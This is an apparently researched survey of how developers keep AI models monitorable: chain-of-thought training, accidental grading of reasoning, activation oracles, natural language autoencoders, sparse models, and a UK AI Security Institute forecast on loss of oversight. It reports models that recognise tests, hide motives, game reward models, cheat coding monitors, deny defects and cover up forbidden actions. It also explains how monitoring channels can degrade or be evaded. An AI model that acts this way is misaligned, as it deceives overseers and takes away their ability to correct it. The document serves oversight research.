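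The penalty for changing what reasoning means seems important for limiting the method's side effects. The compressed model's accuracy on the science questions was 46.6% with the penalty and 27.4% without it. In the coding test, dropping the penalty let the monitor catch more cheating but raised false alarms to 20.1%. But the customer support model did better without it and stopped denying defects altogether. A developer would have to tune the penalty for each model.

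Anwar and colleagues also trained a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 whose reasoning they had not degraded. They then tested how well a text monitor and a linear probe could predict from part of the model's reasoning whether its answer to a harmful request would be safe. On one benchmark, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the probe's rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Both also improved on two other benchmarks. Because the reward depended only on the text, the probe's improvement suggests that one objective can make both text and activations more useful as evidence.

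A model could cheat this objective by copying its answer into its reasoning, but removing the copies hardly changed the monitorability results. The models did not become noticeably better at following instructions about their reasoning once the researchers controlled for its length. The researchers did not test whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Scaling up could also take a lot of compute, because the method scores every output against every piece of reasoning in its group. Eight attempts need 64 scores, and each score takes longer on a long agent task.

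The method works poorly for models such as GPT-6 Astra that can solve more problems without written reasoning. It can reward a model for writing text that predicts its output, but it can't force the model to reason in that text. A model that made a decision silently and then reported it accurately would also earn the reward, though an accurate report would be enough for many monitoring purposes.

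### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training the chain of thought for anything except better outputs and actions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they went against this advice by mistake.

In some of OpenAI's RL, a language model grades each attempt by reading a record of it, and the score affects the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how some of these graders could see the reasoning of the model being trained. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake after it built a system to detect such errors automatically and ran it on past training.

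OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect. Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model.

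Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed. Redwood's reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Much of the remaining concern was about rare statements. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave only those a lower score, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thought such suppression was plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

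Frontier training runs are so large that even weak pressure could matter. OpenAI's measurements could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as the review supposes for illustration, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more RL than almost any published study of damage to monitorability has used. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, and rare statements about goals might respond differently.

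If a model did learn to leave out such statements, its reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as it happened. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might learn to leave out such statements too.

Anthropic's largest known error affected a bigger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the reasoning to the reward. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning to oversight, apparently because its priorities on this were unclear.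 Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake, but that was before OpenAI's disclosure.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the error, which affected 8% of samples. The chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would miss an error that affects 0.01% of samples 99% of the time, so Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in many transcripts and checks whether the reward changes.

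Preventing such accidents won't remove the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe, even if the monitor never sees that reasoning. One author at Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. The author thinks a more likely main cause than the accidents is that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate private reasoning from visible output, so training one affects the other.

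### Keeping chosen information readable in activations

Rewarding readable activations can also go wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) starts with tools that describe an activation in text, which a second network then uses to try to rebuild the activation. An obvious way to make a model work better with such a tool is to train its activations to be closer to the rebuilt versions.

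The two-number model shows the problem with this. Suppose the tool captures x but misses y, so it rebuilds the activation (2, −1) as (2, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.89. If training shrinks y until the activation is (2, −0.1), the similarity rises to 0.999, but the description is no better and the information y carried has almost disappeared. If training continues until y is always 0, no probe can recover that information.

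Dingeto saw this in small models trained on made-up stories that filled a fixed template with a name, a place, an object and other details. At every strength tested, the objective removed details that probes could previously read. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so outdated probes were not the only cause. The models predicted text as well as before, so an operator watching only that measure would not have noticed the loss.

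Another option is to fit a probe once and keep using it as training continues. In Dingeto's experiments, such probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps because the model's representations drifted. A layer can change how it encodes a place without making the model's predictions worse, because later layers can adjust to the new encoding.

The information survived here. A label-free repair like Duan's, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes' full performance in all nine cases, including six pairs of models trained separately. A rotation alone recovered only about half of that performance, so the activations had also been stretched or skewed.

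The collapse was much faster than anything Tsatsos or Duan saw, but these models were tiny. Dingeto's supervised runs on the stories lasted only 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps is a large part of such a model's training. Fine-tuning a model after extensive pretraining usually changes it less.

Dingeto's own method, called RECAP, trains probes together with the model:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w · probe loss

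The weight w sets how much readability counts. The probes must predict facts the developer chose in advance, such as the place in the story, so the model gains nothing by erasing information a tool can't read. In the story models, new probes trained separately recovered all the chosen details that the activations could contain, and the text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Dingeto evaluated the models with separate probes because a model and the probes trained with it could adapt to each other.

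The method also worked on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen facts were mainly whether particular common words had appeared in the recent text:

| Number of chosen words | AUC of new probes | Increase in text-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 64 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

The increase in loss for 64 words is too small to distinguish from zero. The increase for 512 words is substantial, roughly as large as a year of OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining loss, though OpenAI made that progress with far larger models and different text.

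The first attempt with 512 words failed. Most of the words are absent from any given passage, so the training probes could get a low loss by always answering "absent". This would have looked like success without a check using new, separate probes, which could read nothing more from the activations. Dingeto fixed the problem by giving the rare positive cases more weight.

The benefit also disappeared quickly when supervision stopped. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the new probes' average AUC on the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of an untreated model. Supervising every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. A lab that used this method only in pretraining could therefore lose most of it during RL.

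A developer also has to choose in advance which information to make readable. On words outside the chosen set, the treated model was no easier to read than the untreated one. Reliable labels for deception are hard to get, unlike labels for common words. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen information, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may hardly have used them.

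### Setting most of the weights to zero

Developers can also build readability into a model's structure. In an ordinary transformer, each component connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how the model does a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

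They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components and connections, that could do the task while every component outside it was held at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models.

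The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the text, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to predict the matching closing mark. Removing the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

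Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a mistake. When closing a list, the model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one in 10 averages 0.1. Two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so a long nested list produces a weaker signal than a short simple one. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and the same prediction held for dense models of similar ability, which are much harder to read.

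Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed size, sparser models are also less capable. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of capability and readability, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. Harder tasks also had messier circuits, with some components serving several purposes.

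Using sparse models to explain an existing dense model might take less compute. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training a sparse model this way only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would need less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does.

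Later work has studied weight-sparse models in more detail, but not at a much larger scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The dense models used for comparison were also small, including one with 70 million parameters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still reported that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that weight-sparse training is substantially more expensive than ordinary training.

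## Anthropic's tools that translate activations into text

Since late 2025, Anthropic and others have trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. This is an alternative to changing a model so that existing tools can read it. When a new model encodes things differently, researchers can retrain the model that reads it. Such differences then matter less than how much the retraining costs and how far people can trust the descriptions.

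### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) builds on LatentQA, an earlier method that others had tried only on narrow tasks.

To use an oracle, researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at one of the placeholders:

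h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The formula rescales the recorded activation v to the length of h, then adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) gives the same sum. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its length. Its remaining layers process the sum as usual, and it writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some used conversations in which hidden instructions gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the trait. Others were yes/no questions based on seven standard classification tasks. The rest needed no labels, because the oracle only had to write the words that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

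The researchers then applied the oracles, without retraining, to fine-tuned versions of the same models. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had been trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to follow coded instructions and conceal them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%. However, a simple prompting trick did better on one of the three secret-keeping tests by having the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

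An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues addressed the problem by fine-tuning models on made-up biographies and then showing them only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore reading some information that was not in the text, but they missed most of it.

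The oracles had not learned to express uncertainty, so they often answered even when they had little evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in oracles they trained for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also change the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points.

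*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes partial fixes, including better conversational data, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better version of the training task that needs no labels.

### Translating an activation without a question

An oracle answers only the questions researchers think to ask, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. If researchers ask whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't require a question.

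Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

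If the real activations lie at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones lie at an average squared distance of 1.25 from the real ones, the FVE is 0.75. An NLA that always returned the mean would score 0.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short notes on what a model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the notes. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the verbalizer for explanations that the reconstructor can turn back into the original activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from those explanations. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

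The reward in the second stage doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the explanations, and this kind of reward damaged DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They prevented this by starting from readable notes and penalising the verbalizer for straying from its starting point, but the writing still got steadily worse during training.

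The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They think enough further training would probably produce such a code.

### What the explanations revealed

The most convincing results are those the researchers could confirm in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

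The researchers also tested whether the explanations described something that affected the model's behaviour. In a toy experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not give odd numbers as the answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

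A more important use for safety is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if any of their explanations referred to a test. It reports that this happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of tests for destructive actions, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was under 1% for real conversations with users.

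The comparison between tests and real use is more informative than the percentages themselves. If mentions of a test were spread evenly at random, 26% of responses would count as aware even if only about 0.6% of explanations contained one. Checking 200 tokens instead of 50 would give a much higher figure. Still, the measured rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. The method can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text.

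The researchers also ran an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to discover a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data. Another team had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to conceal its motive and to exploit known flaws in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools succeeded in under 3%. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on generic text revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them.

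That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about the flaws in reward models, and sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about them. The text from one trained two-thirds of the way through the model covered only particular habits. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

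### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. Another said that a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle, but the passage didn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more often right about the theme of a text than about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not remove them.

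These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about a text with the text, but there is no similar way to check a claim that a model is planning to deceive its grader. Some of the researchers' rules of thumb may also apply to such claims, but the researchers tested them only on claims about the input. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises this objection, arguing that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

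Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The verbalizer could also miss something the activation does contain, since a model might hold information that it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. They therefore recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator tool that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

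### The cost of a new reader for every model

Unlike a new SAE, a new oracle or NLA has no features for researchers to label, because its output is already in words. The published training costs are modest:

| Tool | Model it reads | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.1 GPU-hours |
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100 hours |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200 hours |
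| NLA, RL stage only | Gemma-3-27B | about 576 H100 hours |

The last figure comes from training on 16 GPUs for a day and a half, which raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Per parameter, this NLA took more than ten times as much GPU time as the larger oracle. Further improvement also takes more and more training, because the FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If a tenfold increase in steps raises the FVE by a given amount, raising it by that amount again takes about ten times as many additional steps.

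Retraining would still take a small share of a frontier developer's compute. As a very rough guide, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. If the compute needed to train an NLA grew in proportion to the size of the model, the RL stage of an NLA for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the pretraining total. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn, however, that the whole process could take prohibitive amounts of time and compute at frontier scale, although Anthropic has trained NLAs for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

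Running an NLA is a bigger obstacle. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading all of an agent's 200,000-token attempt at a task would take 100 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of anything longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers can read a sample instead, but they might miss a brief thought about cheating.

Tools that need less compute are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool that shows which words an activation points towards. It uses only one linear map per layer, so it needs far less compute than a second language model. It reveals concepts that a model uses in intermediate steps of its reasoning, but as separate words rather than an explanation.

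Developers may not need to retrain these tools for every model update. The oracles' main tests all used fine-tuned models whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on a version of the model from before RL or early in RL, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer to other versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. The fine-tuned models in the oracle tests had changed in only one or two ways, and a long RL run on agent tasks might change a model much more. A useful test would apply one NLA to checkpoints throughout such a run and compare it with NLAs retrained along the way.

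Such a test shouldn't rely on reconstruction alone. Suppose training swaps the coordinates in the two-number model, so that a false statement moves from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The old verbalizer might describe that point as a true statement, since true statements used to lie on that side. The old reconstructor could still turn the description into (−1, 2), so the FVE would stay high even though the description was wrong, and further RL would reward it. The first stage of training ties words to their meanings, so developers might have to repeat it on the new model's activations, then test the new NLA on texts whose properties they already know.

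### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

These tools make a model's activations easier to read without explaining how the model works. Many interpretability researchers originally hoped to take a network apart and describe how all its components produce its behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that it might be possible to understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

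Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this aim as its main goal in 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that he had changed his mind, and the team explained its reasons in December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now works on problems it expects to matter for the safety of advanced AI, and judges its methods by how well they do on practical tasks.

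The team's experience with SAEs was an important reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce their reconstruction error, and later concluded that it had learned little from this work about whether SAEs were useful. It had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

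Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. To suppress this awareness, researchers found a direction for it by comparing a single pair of prompts, then subtracted that direction from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not beat this simpler method, despite years of work on them.

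Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring models for misalignment they don't express in their text, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

Several of Lindsey's reasons concern recent models. Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what it was representing internally when it did so. Written reasoning has also become less dependable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra, and thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors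 that read activations.

Neither team blames new training methods for making activations harder to read. Most of the obstacles Google DeepMind lists predate those methods. One is superposition, the idea that networks pack many unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Another is self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates when researchers disable a part, so the experiment doesn't reveal what that part did. SAEs have also always left a sizeable share of activations unexplained.

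A newer item on the list is that models increasingly work by writing long text, calling tools and responding to the results, so explaining a single pass through the network is no longer enough to explain their behaviour. The team also says that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought. Training on reasoning and agent tasks encourages this way of working, so it has probably made models' behaviour harder to explain fully, even if each activation is as readable as before.

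### The case for full explanation

Some researchers think the field is giving up on complete reverse-engineering too early. Google DeepMind calls it "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people were working on it full-time.

One researcher commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone chosen their research for its benefits within ten years. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from small steps. A long-standing critic of the field wrote that the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

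The most direct challenge comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata reports that most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of parameters.

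Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still far from explaining how a language model plans a deception. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

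If the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could study a new model's neurons directly instead of first training an SAE or NLA to translate them. After each round of training, they would still need to check whether a neuron does what it did in the base model.

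## The UK AI Security Institute's expert forecast

A tool that works on today's models may not work on the next ones, so developers also need some idea of how models are likely to change. The UK AI Security Institute published a forecast, *Loss of Oversight*, in May 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They considered five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each, they asked what overseers rely on today, how that could fail and what developers could do to preserve it.

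The UK AI Security Institute found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, which it calls degradation pathways. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers act.

### How the institute rated the risks

Taylor explains in a summary of the report that each pathway is rated for severity and likelihood. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high. At the top level, the pathway would substantially compromise a channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood follows a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a pathway rated "likely" has a 55% to 75% chance of causing damage at its rated severity before AI research and development is fully automated.

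The ratings are the institute's own judgements, informed by the interviews, rather than an average of the experts' probabilities. The forecast runs until full automation rather than to a fixed date, so it covers two years if full automation comes in 2028 and fourteen if it comes in 2040. This makes it relevant to safety, since developers need oversight most while people still do some of the work, but also hard to score.

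Taylor and colleagues are more confident that oversight as a whole will degrade than that any particular pathway will occur. Suppose five pathways each have a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they all depend on a single cause, so that either all occur or none do, the chance is 30%. The institute's pathways share causes, especially rising capability, so a long list supports the overall conclusion less than it would if the pathways were independent.

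The institute's overall judgements differ considerably between channels:

| Channel | Judgement in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The most informative signal at present, but under significant pressure |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight, not sufficient by itself |
| Tests before release | Increasingly threatened by models that recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Memory and learning | Readable while stored as text; vector memory or continual changes to the weights could undermine oversight |
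| Activations | A promising backstop, not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere |
| Training for honesty | Promising but early, and may not carry over to real use |

In the report, Taylor and colleagues treat representational drift mainly as something to measure. They list it with no-CoT capability and the ability to evade monitors among the properties developers need to keep tracking. Taylor personally recommends finding out whether concepts change during reinforcement learning (RL), and whether such changes make it harder to build good tools afterwards. Dingeto's and Duan's experiments suggest that new or repaired probes usually recover what old ones lose, but the models were small and the concepts simple.

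The forecast's judgement on activations depends on the tool used to read them. Developers already use linear probes in some products, while auditors use more advanced tools experimentally. Activations would remain if reasoning text disappeared, but a developer who relied on them alone would lose the most informative signal and depend on tools that are not ready for most safety-critical uses.

Taylor is personally fairly positive about the present. When AI systems deliberately do something bad, people can usually catch them, and auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. Hidden behaviours that the model doesn't know about, such as a response to a rare trigger, are much harder to find. Taylor considers growing capability the main problem, ahead of the more specific risks from training and architecture. Changing how models are trained would therefore preserve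 only part of today's oversight.

The report therefore advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile channels out of training, so that they have independent evidence for checking the others. It also advises them to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs that let investigators reconstruct an incident. Developers should also forecast whether the properties a safety argument relies on will last, so that such arguments "do not silently expire".

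### Will activations replace written reasoning?

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. A model that uses latent reasoning passes activations from one step to the next instead of writing its intermediate steps as text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that this change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight.

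The main argument for expecting this is that text carries little information per token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An activation with 4,000 entries, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 64,000 bits. A model would use only a fraction of that, but it could still pass on far more than one word, including several possible next steps at once, which it would have to write out one after another in text.

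An early experiment with latent reasoning gave mixed results. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained the small model GPT-2 to use its last activation as its next input. On a logic task that required searching a network of relations, it was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same model with written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% with written reasoning. Latent reasoning helped when the model had to keep track of several paths, but it could not generally replace written reasoning, even in a model this small.

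Latent reasoning is also slower to train. When a model learns to predict an existing text, every token is known in advance, so the hardware can process the whole passage at once. In latent reasoning, each step depends on the activation from the step before, so the hardware has to compute the steps in order. This is a serious disadvantage in pretraining, but it matters less in RL, where a model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time. The shift of compute towards RL could therefore make latent reasoning more attractive, even if RL on ordinary models leaves their text readable. Text keeps some of its advantage in RL, because once an attempt is finished, the hardware can process all its tokens together to compute the update.

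Text has other uses that developers would be reluctant to give up. An agent has to communicate with people, programs and models that don't share its activations. Written reasoning also lets engineers see why an attempt failed, and lets one model learn from another's work. But developers could keep these uses even if a model thought in activations for most of a task and wrote only what others need.

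Developers can also decline to use such designs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, although it treats legibility as one consideration among many. A developer would be under much more pressure to adopt a design if it expected a large gain in capability or thought a competitor was about to adopt the same design.

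Redwood Research (2026) wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or let agents exchange activations. To make this practical, it has also developed a version of opaque serial depth, a measure that approximates how many consecutive reasoning steps a model can take without putting any of them into words. An ordinary model with 60 layers can take about 60 steps before it has to write a token. If it could pass activations forward through 500 latent steps, it could take 500 × 60, or 30,000.

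The number shows how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, rather than how much a model does. But developers can calculate it before training a model, whereas they can measure monitorability only afterwards.

The question of whether latent reasoning will "take over" omits designs that combine latent and written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which adds hidden steps while the model still produces text. Developers could keep adding such steps, each making monitoring modestly harder, without deciding to abandon written reasoning. That seems more likely in the near term than a sudden replacement, because it lets developers keep the practical uses of text.

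### Will reinforcement learning produce concepts that people lack?

The experts also disagreed about how many non-human concepts models will have and how much these will matter. Probes use human-supplied labels, and oracles and natural language autoencoders produce descriptions in human language. If a model relied on a concept with no human equivalent, all of these tools might miss it or produce a misleading label for it.

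Those who expect few such concepts can point out that language models learn from human writing, and that different models trained on similar data often end up with similar representations. Some concepts may also be more useful than others whatever a system is trained on. For example, any system that plays chess well has to keep track of threats to its king.

The opposing argument is that RL trains a model on its own attempts instead of a fixed body of human text. Something that happens to work early in a run affects what the model tries next, so two runs can settle on different strategies, neither of which needs to resemble a person's. The more of a model's training is RL, the less reason there is to expect its concepts to converge with ours. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* goes further, arguing that a model with a private internal notation could quickly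 develop representations that no longer overlap with human reasoning.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a useful test of whether RL alone leads to alien concepts. It had no human examples and learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, so it should have alien concepts if RL alone leads to them.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

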